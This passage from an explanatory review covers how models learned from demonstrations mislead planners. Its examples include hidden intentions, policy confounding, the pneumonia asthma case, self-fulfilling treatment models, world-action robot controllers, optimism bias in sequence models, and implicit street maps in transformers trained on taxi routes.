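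The planner can also make its choice depend on the intention, which the model samples during a simulated walk before the planner picks an action. The planner's best rule is to follow the intention, which earns 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, the same as the demonstrator's intentions would earn in the forest. Because this is below 0.6, the planner stays home.

An intention is much easier to predict than an image, but it carries less information. The 0.425 is below the best policy's 0.5 because the demonstrator misjudges one bear in ten. If staying home were worth 0.45, the planner would wrongly stay. Rezende and colleagues suggest improving the policy and retraining the model on the new data. A developer could also use a richer z, such as the probabilities the policy gives to each action or the program's entire internal state, but this would be harder to predict.

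The demonstrator doesn't have to be good. A demonstrator who meant to hug 10% of teddies and 90% of grizzlies would lose 0.175 per walk on average, but a planner could earn 0.425 by doing the opposite of each intention.

Exploration helps much less if the log doesn't record intentions. If a coin toss replaced one action in five, 82% of the recorded hugs would be of teddies, and the uncorrected model would predict 0.73 for "forest, hug". The planner would still leave home. The same noise is enough for a full correction if the log includes the intentions.

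This method suits demonstrators that are programs, because their developers can log any step of the computation between state and action. A recording of a person doesn't include those steps. An annotator could ask people what they meant to do, but the answers would have to include everything they saw that affected their actions.

### Bears, ghosts and a maze

Rezende and colleagues first calculated what each model would learn from 500 randomly generated FuzzyBear policies, assuming perfect training. The uncorrected model's value predictions became unrealistically high as the policies improved. Planning with the corrected model always produced a plan at least as good as the policy that generated its data, and the predicted value was achievable in the forest.

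They then trained models on a demonstrator that visited the forest half the time and acted correctly there with probability 0.9. A second program learned a policy entirely inside each model. The policy learned in the uncorrected model was predicted to earn more than 0.6 but earned less, while the one learned in the corrected model earned the predicted 0.6. In MiniPacman, a small version of the arcade game with randomly moving ghosts, all the models learned from the same existing player, and the uncorrected model again led to lower scores.

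MuZero, a program that plans with a partial model, did better than this analysis suggests. When the walker decides to enter the forest, it has not yet seen a bear, so the estimated value of "forest" alone is correct. The estimate becomes biased only when the search adds "hug". MuZero averages estimates from different depths of its search, so the correct early estimate makes it less likely to explore the forest further.

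The last test was a three-dimensional maze in which food appeared at random on the left or the right. Here z was the set of action probabilities. The corrected model generated food in about half of its simulated walks, as it should, while the uncorrected model generated it too often. Later in training, the corrected model also generated food too often, because the agent's behaviour had become almost deterministic and the data included few other actions. Rezende and colleagues say that continued exploration avoids this.

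*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* measured how much exploration helps when the hidden information is the agents' intentions. It replaced a share of the demonstrators' actions with random ones in three simulated coordination tasks, such as two agents passing each other in a narrow corridor. As this share grew, prediction errors under an adversarial policy fell, by up to about a hundredfold in the navigation task. Adding demonstrations with the same amount of noise made little difference. When the model could observe the full state, giving it a map of which variables affect which also made little difference.

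Using random actions requires exponentially more recordings as the number of agents grows. With 10% noise, two agents act at random at the same moment on one step in 100, and three on one step in 1,000. The study's error bound has the same form. The researchers also advise against adding uniform noise to physical robots or safety-critical systems without a separate safety layer.

### When a habit makes the key redundant

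In FuzzyBear, the developer decides what the model leaves out, but a learner can also come to ignore information it receives. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) imagines an office robot that fetches coffee through a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy. Until then, it had entered that room only to make copies, so it had learned to make them whenever it was there, regardless of what it had been asked to do.

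Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that a learner uses. A policy confounds Φ if the expected reward after some action depends on whether the policy led the learner to Φ(s) or an experimenter put it there:

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

The same definition applies to predictions of the next state, so it covers world models too, although the experiments used systems that learn policies and value estimates.

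In the key-and-door task, the learner walks along a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. It earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without. In Suau's version, the learner sees its location, numbered 0 to 6, and whether it has the key, and every training run starts at location 2. Once the learner habitually fetches the key first, it always has the key when it gets to location 6, so "move right at location 6" works as well as "move right at location 6 if you have the key". A learner that follows the simpler rule walks to the door and earns nothing when the researchers start it at location 6 without the key.

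The 2023 experiments used this task, without the display of the key, and two other small grid worlds. In one, a coloured signal at the start of a maze indicates the right goal. The learner takes the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other, so its location soon gives the same information as the signal. Suau and colleagues then added ice that pushed the learner from one path to the other, and it went to the wrong goal. They call this a failure of *out-of-trajectory generalisation* because all these detours were possible in the original environments.

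PPO, a method that trains only on data from its current policy, first improved on the altered tasks and then got worse as it settled into a routine. DQN, which also trains on stored experience from its earlier policies, kept performing optimally, but this depended on how much experience it stored. In the maze with the coloured signal, it did well with 100,000 stored experiences. With 10,000, its performance on ice fell because experience from its recent routine had replaced the early exploration. Keeping 10% of its actions random could prevent this. Random actions on 20% of steps also protected PPO in that maze, but random actions were not enough in the key-and-door task.

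For a world model trained on demonstrations, a counterpart to DQN's large memory would be a dataset with recordings of novices as well as experts. If every recording shows an expert who arrives with the key, a model can fit the data perfectly by predicting that the door opens whenever someone reaches the end of the corridor. A few recordings of people who forgot the key would contradict that prediction.

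Suau's follow-up found that the choice of training signal matters as well. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to a score. The score can be the action's value or its *advantage*, which is that value minus the average value of the situation. At location 6, moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. With values as scores, a failed attempt to open the door is therefore multiplied by zero and teaches the learner nothing. The advantages are different:

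| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the habit strengthens, the usual success hardly changes the policy, but a rare failure changes it a lot. PPO did well in the altered versions of all three tasks when trained on advantages, and poorly when trained on values. Many implementations rescale the advantages in each batch, and doing so removed the benefit. Suau suspects this rescaling is why PPO failed in the 2023 experiments, where it already used advantages. Larger batches, which are more likely to contain rare cases, helped in two of the three tasks.

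The researchers designed these grid worlds to produce policy confounding, and they make no claim about how often it occurs in realistic settings. Using advantages also requires some failures in the data, which a learner that can still explore may produce but a fixed set of expert recordings may lack.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known medical example concerns which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of using a patient's condition on arrival to predict whether they would die. The data covered 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, with 9,847 used for training and the rest for testing. The results looked good. Of the 30% or so of patients the methods rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

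*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how a program in the wider project learned a readable rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher, but a triage system based on this rule could have sent them home.

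In this case, the model had the information the doctors reacted to, but not their reaction. With treatment t missing from the inputs, it averaged over the doctors' policy, as an action-free predictor does:

p(death | asthma) = Σ_t π(t | asthma) p(death | asthma, t)

Suppose 95% of asthmatic patients went to intensive care and 5% of them died, while 25% of the asthmatics who didn't go died. The model would give asthmatics a risk of death of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 6%, well below the 10.9% for all patients in the records. That estimate is accurate for asthmatics who get the usual treatment, but it is the wrong number for deciding whether to give them that treatment.

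Adding the treatment to the inputs would not be enough. Every patient in the data was in hospital, so the records contain no outcomes of care at home. The records may also omit confounders. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives socioeconomic status as a medical example. Researchers usually cannot solve this by randomising care, because withholding a treatment they believe to be effective would be unethical.

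The project's neural networks were more accurate than the alternatives. On one dataset, the network's AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see and change the weight it gave asthma. They also knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the network, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns they could not see, for example about pregnant women, who might also receive especially aggressive care.

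Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on the 14,199 records. It adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for some pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each score as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, and they proposed deleting the asthma score or redrawing its graph by hand. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and they suspected the same cause.

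Such repairs depend on an expert noticing that a pattern is implausible, and an expert would probably miss a lowered risk that looked medically reasonable. Deleting the asthma score also leaves the true risk at home unknown, and related features such as wheezing could still reproduce part of the pattern.

### Accurate predictions and worse treatment

If a hospital had used the uncorrected model to send asthmatic patients home, many patients with low predicted risks would have died, and the model's accuracy would have dropped. Monitoring that accuracy would have revealed the mistake, but only after the deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a harmful model can also pass this kind of check.

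In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who benefited.

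Suppose there are equally many patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. The new policy stops treating fast-growing tumours, which lowers overall survival from 50% to 40%. It also raises the model's AUC for predicting survival from 0.60 to 0.71, because the difference in survival between the two groups has doubled.

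The asthma model and the radiotherapy model both direct treatment away from people who need it. The asthma model predicts that these people will do well, so losing treatment would prove it wrong, but the radiotherapy model predicts that they will do badly, and losing treatment confirms its prediction.

A check of *calibration* would catch the problem in the radiotherapy example. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. After the change of policy, only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours do. But a drop in calibration does not show whether a model has done harm. If doctors give an effective treatment to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, the treatment makes the predictions wrong by preventing some of the heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting with one yes-or-no feature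 and a uniform earlier treatment policy, that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed anyone's outcome. They recommend judging such models by their effect on treatment and on patients' health. Cooper and colleagues had already called for pneumonia predictions to be validated carefully, preferably in randomised trials, before doctors relied on them.

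## Planners that take both futures and actions from recordings

A hospital's risk model predicts survival and leaves the choice of treatment to a doctor. In robotics, developers increasingly train one system, called a *world-action model*, to predict both the future and the robot's next action. They often do this by adapting a video generator to recordings of robots at work. Whether the robot can outdo its demonstrator depends on how it uses the predicted future, even though predicting before it moves may make it look as if it is planning.

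### Three ways to choose a turn

Three designs can learn from the same recordings. The first copies the recorded action, as in behaviour cloning. The second predicts a future and then uses an *inverse dynamics model* to infer the action that leads to it. This model is a network that takes two successive moments and outputs the action between them. The third predicts the outcome of each candidate action and picks the one with the best outcome.

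The woman at the fork turns left on 60% of mornings, and a left turn leads to the bridge with probability 0.95. A copy of her policy also turns left on 60% of mornings. The second design first draws a road at the rate at which it occurs in her recordings, and then infers the turn:

| Predicted road | Chance of predicting it | Chance that she turned left, given this road | Resulting left turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
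| Bridge | 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Ring road | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The left turns add up to 0.6, her own rate, as they must under Yu's result for ideal training. To see why, let h be the recorded history up to the decision and y the future. Then

∫ p(y|h) p(a|h,y) dy = p(a|h)

The product inside the integral is the joint probability of a future and an action, so integrating over all futures gives the probability of the action. Morin, Byeon and colleagues had derived the same result for expert demonstrations a few months earlier in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026).

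If the ring road became the faster route, the first two designs would keep turning left on six mornings in ten, while the third would turn right every day. But the second design's two networks already contain what the third needs. By Bayes' rule,

p(y|h,a) = p(y|h) p(a|h,y) / p(a|h)

so the chance of reaching the bridge after a left turn is 0.57 × 1 / 0.6 = 0.95. A developer could calculate the outcomes of each turn in this way and compare them. Yu points out that this gives a valid planner only if the recordings cover the actions and no confounder distorts their effects.

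### Conditions of the equivalence

Yu's result assumes that both designs learn from the same recordings and have the same information when they act. It also assumes that their networks can represent the true probabilities and that training finds them exactly. The second design must also sample futures in proportion to their probability. If it always chose the most likely future, it would predict the bridge every day and always turn left. That policy would differ from the woman's, but it would use no better information about which road is faster.

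Small errors can add up over a long task. If the errors in the three learned parts (the copied policy, the future predictor and the inverse model) sum to at most 1% at every step, then under Yu's bound the two designs' average scores on a 50-step task can differ by up to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the demonstrator has private information, both designs still match how often she takes each action, but not when she takes it. On the commute with the radio report, the woman averages 21 minutes because she turns right onto the ring road only on the four mornings in ten when the bridge is jammed. A copy without the radio also turns right on 40% of mornings, but at random. An uninformed left turn averages 33 minutes and the ring road takes 30, so the copy averages 0.6 × 33 + 0.4 × 30 = 31.8 minutes.

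The equality also holds only for histories that occur in the recordings, so it does not determine what either design will do in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the largest practical differences have appeared.

### Why predicting a future can still help

An inverse model is often easier to learn than a policy. In a maze, a step from one cell to the cell on its right means that the agent moved right, wherever it was. That rule covers the whole maze, whereas a policy has to store the correct turn for every junction. Morin and colleagues found that a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds of model, learned the inverse model perfectly but could not learn the policy. They also ran tests on 16 simple video games, with few labelled actions and many unlabelled recordings. In nine games, training a policy on actions inferred by an inverse model did far better than copying only the labelled actions.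 It made little or no difference in the other seven.

The second reason is that a demonstrator may vary her actions when several are equally good. Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, calculate how much knowing the true future reduces the squared error in predicting the action:

Δ = E[ Var( E[a | s, s′] ) ]

Here the variance is over the futures s′ that can follow state s. If left is coded as 1 and right as 0, the woman's choice at the fork has a variance of 0.24. Knowing which road she took reduces that variance by 0.21. At decision time, however, the program has to predict the road, and errors in that prediction make the reduction smaller.

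Predicting the future first can still greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In four navigation tasks with human demonstrations, Schäfer and colleagues found that copying needed three times as many demonstrations on average, and up to five times as many, to match a program that made such predictions. In a modern 3D video game, copying needed 66% more demonstrations.

The two parts can also learn from different data, in which case Yu's assumptions no longer hold. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018), an agent learns its inverse model from its own experience before it sees any demonstrations. World-action models usually start from a video generator trained on large amounts of footage other than the demonstrations.

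Researchers disagree about whether such a robot needs to predict a future while it is working. *Fast-WAM* (2026) found that skipping the prediction at that stage reduced performance only a little, while removing video prediction from training reduced it much more. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) compared two robot controllers built on the same pretrained video model. The first generated a future, and the second took its action from the video model's internal features for the current image. On simulated tasks like those in training, the first succeeded in 98.5% of attempts and the second in 97.6%. On three new tasks with a real robot, the first succeeded in 80.0% and the second in 13.3%.

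The two controllers had the same pretraining, so extra data alone does not explain this gap. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the action network made poor use of the video model's knowledge unless it received a specific future. That future did not need to be a finished image, since their method recovers most of the benefit by running the video model once, from random noise that corresponds to one possible future. These results show that the second design imitates better in new places. Yu recommends testing whether a system can also compare actions by checking its predictions for several specified actions from the same state.

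### Identical recordings from different environments

The third design has a harder problem because recordings may not determine what each action does. Yu proves this with two pairs of environments. Each environment is like a machine with a light and two buttons, 0 and 1.

With the first pair of machines, the demonstrator always presses button 0 and the light stays off. Button 1 also does nothing on one machine, but it turns on the light on the other. The recordings are identical because nobody presses button 1.

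In the second pair, the demonstrator presses both buttons equally often. Before each press, a coin that only the demonstrator can see lands on 0 or 1, and the demonstrator presses the button with that number. On one machine, the light comes on whenever someone presses button 1. On the other, the light comes on whenever the coin lands on 1, and the buttons do nothing. Both machines produce the same recordings, in which the light comes on after every press of button 1 and never after button 0. But if someone presses button 1 without looking at the coin, the light always comes on at the first machine and only half the time at the second.

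In the first case, a single press of button 1 is enough to identify the machine, because the two machines must respond differently. In the second case, a single press made without regard to the coin is enough only if the light stays off, which rules out the machine with the working button. If the light comes on, it could be either machine. If the light comes on for ten such presses in a row, there is little doubt that the button works, because the machine that follows the coin would produce this result less than once in a thousand attempts.

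Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) add in *WhatIf* that even knowing the exact probability of each action's outcomes doesn't show how often switching actions would do harm. Suppose a robot's usual grasp succeeds in 50% of situations and a new grasp in 60%. The new grasp might work wherever the old one does, and in other situations too. Or, in up to 40% of all situations, it might fail where the old one would have worked. Both possibilities fit the same success rates. Their planner switches from its current plan only if it estimates that the switch will rarely do harm. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions about what two different actions would do in the same situation, since the robot can observe the result of only one.

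### Planning on good luck

A planner can fail even when its model of the environment is correct and there is no hidden confounder. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed this for two methods that treat states, actions and rewards as one sequence, much as a language model treats words.

In one example, a risky action gives a reward of 10 or −10 and a safe one gives 6 or 4, with equal chances in each case. The average reward is 0 for the risky action and 5 for the safe one. The demonstrator picks at random, so the recordings cover both actions equally.

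*Trajectory Transformer* predicts whole sequences of actions and outcomes and searches for the one with the highest total reward. The best sequence is the risky action followed by a payment of 10, so the planner takes the risky action. It effectively computes maxₐ max_y r(a,y), as if it could choose the outcome y as well as the action a. It should instead average over the outcomes and compute maxₐ Σ_y p(y|a) r(a,y).

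*Decision Transformer* does not search. The user specifies a target return R, meaning a total reward, and the program outputs the action that accompanied such returns in the recordings:

p(a|s,R) ∝ π(a|s) p(R|s,a)

With a target reward of 10, the planner always picks the risky action, because the safe one never yielded 10. It would do so even if the risky action yielded 10 only once in a hundred times.

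The formula also contains the demonstrator's policy. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two actions. The first reaches the target 90% of the time, but the demonstrator takes it on only 10% of occasions. The second, taken on the other 90%, reaches the target 20% of the time. Among the recordings that reached the target, the better action appears in 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one third, so a program that samples from this distribution will take the worse action twice as often as the better one.

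In traffic, the lucky outcome may be that another driver cooperates. Villaflor and colleagues simulated one car following another along a straight road for ten seconds. Half the time, the car in front brakes hard at the last possible moment to stop before the 70-metre mark. Otherwise it speeds away. The car behind gets no advance signal of which will happen. It earns points for distance and loses 100 for a crash. The recordings came from controllers that ranged from cautious to so aggressive that they sometimes crashed.

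| Method | Average score | Trips without a crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, aiming for the highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, aiming for the best controller's average return | 68.9 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
| Separate policy and world models | 78.5 | 100% |
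| Best recorded controller | 78.6 | 100% |

Decision Transformer, when given the highest recorded return as its target, crashed every time the car in front braked. A lower target prevented the crashes but made it miss opportunities when the road was clear. Trajectory Transformer's default search discards improbable sequences, so it stayed close to the recorded driving and scored about the same as copying it. With less filtering, Trajectory Transformer sometimes chose a plan in which both cars continued at top speed.

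The researchers' own method trains one model of the driver's behaviour and another of the surroundings. It combines each candidate behaviour with each predicted response of the surroundings, up to 256 combinations, and picks the behaviour whose worst predicted outcome is best. In the example with payments, this rule selects the safe action, whose worst payment is 4. The rule can be too cautious, since it would also prefer a guaranteed payment of 4 to an action that pays 10 in 99% of cases and 3 in the rest.

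The differences were smaller in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, where the programs trained in one town and drove in another. Copying completed 95.3% of routes, Trajectory Transformer 89.0% and the separated models 96.3%. A method that learns cautious value estimates without predicting trajectories completed the most, 99.0%.

### Staying near the recordings

Averaging correctly over outcomes does not help if the model is wrong about an unfamiliar action. Yu notes that a planner may reach situations outside the recordings even when the model is correct within them. Some planners are therefore designed to stay close to the recordings.

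*Model-Based Offline Planning* (Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) uses a copy of the demonstrator's policy to propose actions. At every step, it builds a set of plans by adding random noise to the copied policy's actions, and runs each plan through a learned one-step model. It then averages the plans, giving more weight to those with higher predicted rewards, and carries out the first action of the averaged plan.

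Planning this way can improve greatly on the copied policy. In a task of swinging up and balancing a pole, the program learned from about 50 seconds of recordings. The copied policy scored 229 and the planner scored 803. When random proposals replaced the copied policy, the planner scored 606. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot responded to instructions to move in new directions, but its movement was still biased towards the forward movement in its recordings.

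Another approach lets the program consider any action but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

score(s,a) = predicted reward(s,a) − λ u(s,a)

Here u measures the model's uncertainty, for example as the disagreement among several separately trained models, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO, an earlier method, uses such a penalty when training a policy inside a learned model. Penalizing uncertainty treats rare actions differently from sampling proposals from the demonstrator's policy. If a demonstrator took an action on 2% of 10,000 visits to a state, the model has 200 examples of it and its uncertainty about the action's effects can be fairly low, so the penalty is small. But a set of 20 proposals drawn from the demonstrator's policy, without added noise, would include that action only about a third of the time.

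Argenson and Dulac-Arnold compared their planner with MOPO and with MBPO, a similar method without the penalty, on three simulated bodies. A score of 100 matches a fully trained controller. On recordings that combined mediocre and expert controllers, their planner averaged 77, MOPO 55 and MBPO 24. On more varied recordings, MBPO averaged 40 and their planner 21. Staying close to the demonstrator helped when the recordings were consistent but lowered scores when they already contained a wide range of behaviour. Individual scores varied widely between runs, so the averages are rough.

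Yu's two-action problem from August 2026 is a simple example of the trade-off. A familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. An untried action gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The recordings contain only the familiar action, so they are the same in both environments. Suppose half of the program's models predict 1 for the untried action and half predict 0. The average prediction is then 0.5, and the models' disagreement, measured as a standard deviation, is also 0.5. With a penalty weight of λ, the untried action scores 0.5 − 0.5λ, so any positive λ makes the program choose the familiar action.

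| Rule | Loss if the untried action pays 1 | Loss if it pays 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep to the familiar action | 0.5 | 0 |
| Take the untried action | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin | 0.25 on average | 0.25 on average |
| Try it once, then choose | 0 after the trial | 0 after the trial |

Yu proves that no rule based only on the recordings can guarantee an expected loss below 0.25. A planner that avoids the unfamiliar action has a worst-case loss of 0.5, the same as a plain copy of the demonstrator.

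Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how much the program could lose by it and how often it will use what it learns. Over ten rounds, the familiar action earns 5. Trying the other action first earns 10 if it is good and 4.5 if it is bad, or 7.25 on average if both are equally likely. But if the bad result were a crash that scored −20, the average would fall to −2.75, and staying with the familiar action would be better.

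Penalties for uncertainty address gaps in coverage but give little protection against confounders. On the machines with the hidden coin, the light is on after every recorded press of button 1. Separately trained models would all predict that the button works, so their disagreement would be close to zero. The same applies to the commuter whose phone never recorded a jam on the bridge. To correct such a prediction, a planner needs new evidence or a record of what the demonstrator knew.

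Some robot developers now collect part of that evidence during use. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes Cosmos Policy, a world-action model. Its planning version refines its world model and value estimates with recordings of the policy's own attempts. These attempts can show the effects of actions that the demonstrators avoided, but only if the policy sometimes takes those actions.

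## Street maps learned from taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained similar models on the routes of three simulated drivers, who had different habits but used the same map of Manhattan. They then tested how much of the map each model had learned.

### Three drivers in one city

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A training record gives the starting intersection, the destination, a list of turns such as "north, north-east, east", and a marker for the end of the trip. It does not name the intersections along the way. The models are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to predict the next item in the record. Each model is therefore a behaviour clone, and any map it has is implicit in its predictions of the driver's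 turns.

For the first training set, the researchers took the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi trips from early 2014 and computed the shortest route between each pair. For the second, they recomputed the shortest routes under 50 different patterns of random street delays, like those traffic might cause. For the third, they generated random walks by starting at a random intersection, taking random legal turns, and recording the endpoint as the destination.

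A turn in this city always leads to the same place, so the only uncertainty in a record is the driver's choice. The random driver takes each legal turn some of the time, so the probability of a turn, π(a|s), is above zero exactly when the street exists. The efficient driver gives zero probability to most legal turns as well as to turns that don't exist. Records of trips to one hotel therefore omit streets that lead away from it, just as they omit streets that don't exist. The streets that lead away appear only in records of trips to other destinations.

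The shortest-path set contains plenty of turns (about 112 million, or more than 11,000 per street on average), but it lacks trips in which a driver goes the wrong way for the destination and then recovers.

### Two tests for a map

All three models did very well on the usual measures. Their most likely next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, even for pairs of places that did not occur in training. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

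Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why legal next moves are weak evidence of a map. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A theorem from formal language theory suggests a better test, because for any two different states, some sequence of moves, possibly a long one, is legal from one and not from the other.

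The *compression* test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same corner. Two taxis bound for the same hotel have the same choices once they reach the same corner, whichever streets they took to get there. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the model after the first route, then check that the model gives every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second. If any turn fails, the pair of routes scores zero.

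The *distinction* test measures whether the model correctly predicts, for routes that end at different corners, how the moves possible from there differ. From one corner, a taxi might be able to go north and then east, while from another, going north leads to a street with no way east. *Recall* is the share of these real differences that appear in the model's predictions, and *precision* is the share of predicted differences that are real.

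| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model scores much higher, but these tests favour it in two ways. The routes leading to each corner are random walks, which resemble that model's training data but not efficient trips. The tests also count a turn as rejected if the model gives it a probability below 1%. A model that copied the efficient driver perfectly would give low probabilities to legal turns that waste time, so it would score badly on recall even if it contained a perfect map.

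Lowering the threshold to one in a million raised the efficient-route models' compression scores to 0.70, but their recall stayed below 0.30 because many illegal turns now passed the threshold too. The compression test is also strict. If 30 continuations have 50 turns each, a model that misjudges one turn in 2,000 at random will fail about half the pairs.

### Forced off the route

Detours provide a fairer comparison, since the model only has to reach the destination by legal turns, however inefficient. At each step, with a fixed probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's turn with another legal one, chosen either at random or adversarially (the legal turn the model rated least likely). They always left a way to reach the destination within the length limit. The table shows the percentage of valid routes.

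| Training routes | Type of detour | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
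| Random walks | Adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

In the 1% column, the efficient-route models completed about as many trips as would have met no detour, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a trip fail. A shortest path in the data has about 38 turns, so about 68% of trips (0.99³⁸) would not meet a detour, and the shortest-path model completed 69% and 66%. Noisy routes have about 52 turns, so about 59% would not meet a detour, and the noisy-route model completed 52% and 64%. The estimate is rough because the standard errors are about five points and a random replacement is sometimes the turn the model would have made anyway.

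After a forced turn, the driver is heading the wrong way for the stated destination, which never happens in the training data. To recover, the model must track its position and know which streets lead out from there. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the trained networks and found that the efficient-route models were poor at both.

The researchers first averaged each network's internal activity over many visits to an intersection, then used these averages to work out where the taxi was on new trips. This method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk model, compared with 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one. They also trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's activity which intersection each turn would lead to. These were right 89% of the time for the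 random-walk model, 24% for the shortest-path model and 12% for the noisy one.

Vafa and colleagues had trained a classifier that identified the current intersection from the shortest-path model's internal state 91% of the time. But a classifier can detect information that the network hardly uses. When Beckmann and colleagues edited the internal position signal to place the taxi at a different intersection, the shortest-path model made the correct turn for the new intersection 27% of the time, compared with 82% to 87% for models trained on random walks.

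All three models did contain a signal for the compass bearing of the destination. When the researchers changed that signal, the taxi headed in the new direction, with a typical error of 18 degrees for the random-walk model and 23 to 26 degrees for the others. The general direction and the usual sequence of turns are nearly enough for an efficient trip. As in policy confounding, part of the state is redundant while the driver follows the usual habits but becomes necessary after a detour.

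### The driver or the amount of data

The experiment changed more than how the driver chose routes. The random-walk set has 91 million routes, about 31 times as many as the shortest-path set. Vafa and colleagues trained two sizes of model on each set and reported the one that predicted unseen routes best, which had 89 million parameters (adjustable numbers) for the shortest paths and 1.5 billion for the other two sets. The endpoints also differ, since taxi passengers don't get in and out at random intersections. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

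The results for noisy shortest paths address much of the objection. That set has 31 million routes, ten times as many as the shortest-path set, and the model trained on it is the same size as the random-walk model. It still did no better than the small shortest-path model on compression or detours. More routes, more varied routes and a larger network therefore don't produce a usable map by themselves. The delays stay the same for a whole trip, so the noisy driver may take an unusual route but never makes a mistake and corrects it.

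The noisy set and the random walks still differ threefold in their number of routes. Beckmann and colleagues report figures that address this difference, although they collected them to study how a map emerges during training. They trained a model with 88 million parameters on random walks and tested it at intervals. The table compares this model with the original models when adversarial detours replace 75% of turns. A *token* is one item in a record, usually a turn.

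| Training routes | Parameters | Tokens processed in training | Trips completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 89 million | Several passes over 0.12 billion | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.5 billion | 8.4 billion | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 4.7 billion | 63.1% |
| Random walks, early in training | 88 million | 0.1 billion | 4.0% |
| Random walks, later | 88 million | 0.7 billion | 29.0% |
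| Random walks, end of training | 88 million | 19.7 billion | 77.0% |

The small model had far fewer parameters than the noisy model, and after 0.7 billion tokens it had trained on less than half as much distinct data as the noisy set contains. Yet it completed 29% of trips, while the noisy model completed almost none. The amount of data also matters, as the rise from 4% to 77% shows, but it matters much more when the driver's behaviour reveals the streets. These comparisons don't separate the effect of random turns from that of random endpoints. Training on random walks between real pickup and dropoff points, or on shortest paths between random points, would separate them.

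### Champions and random players

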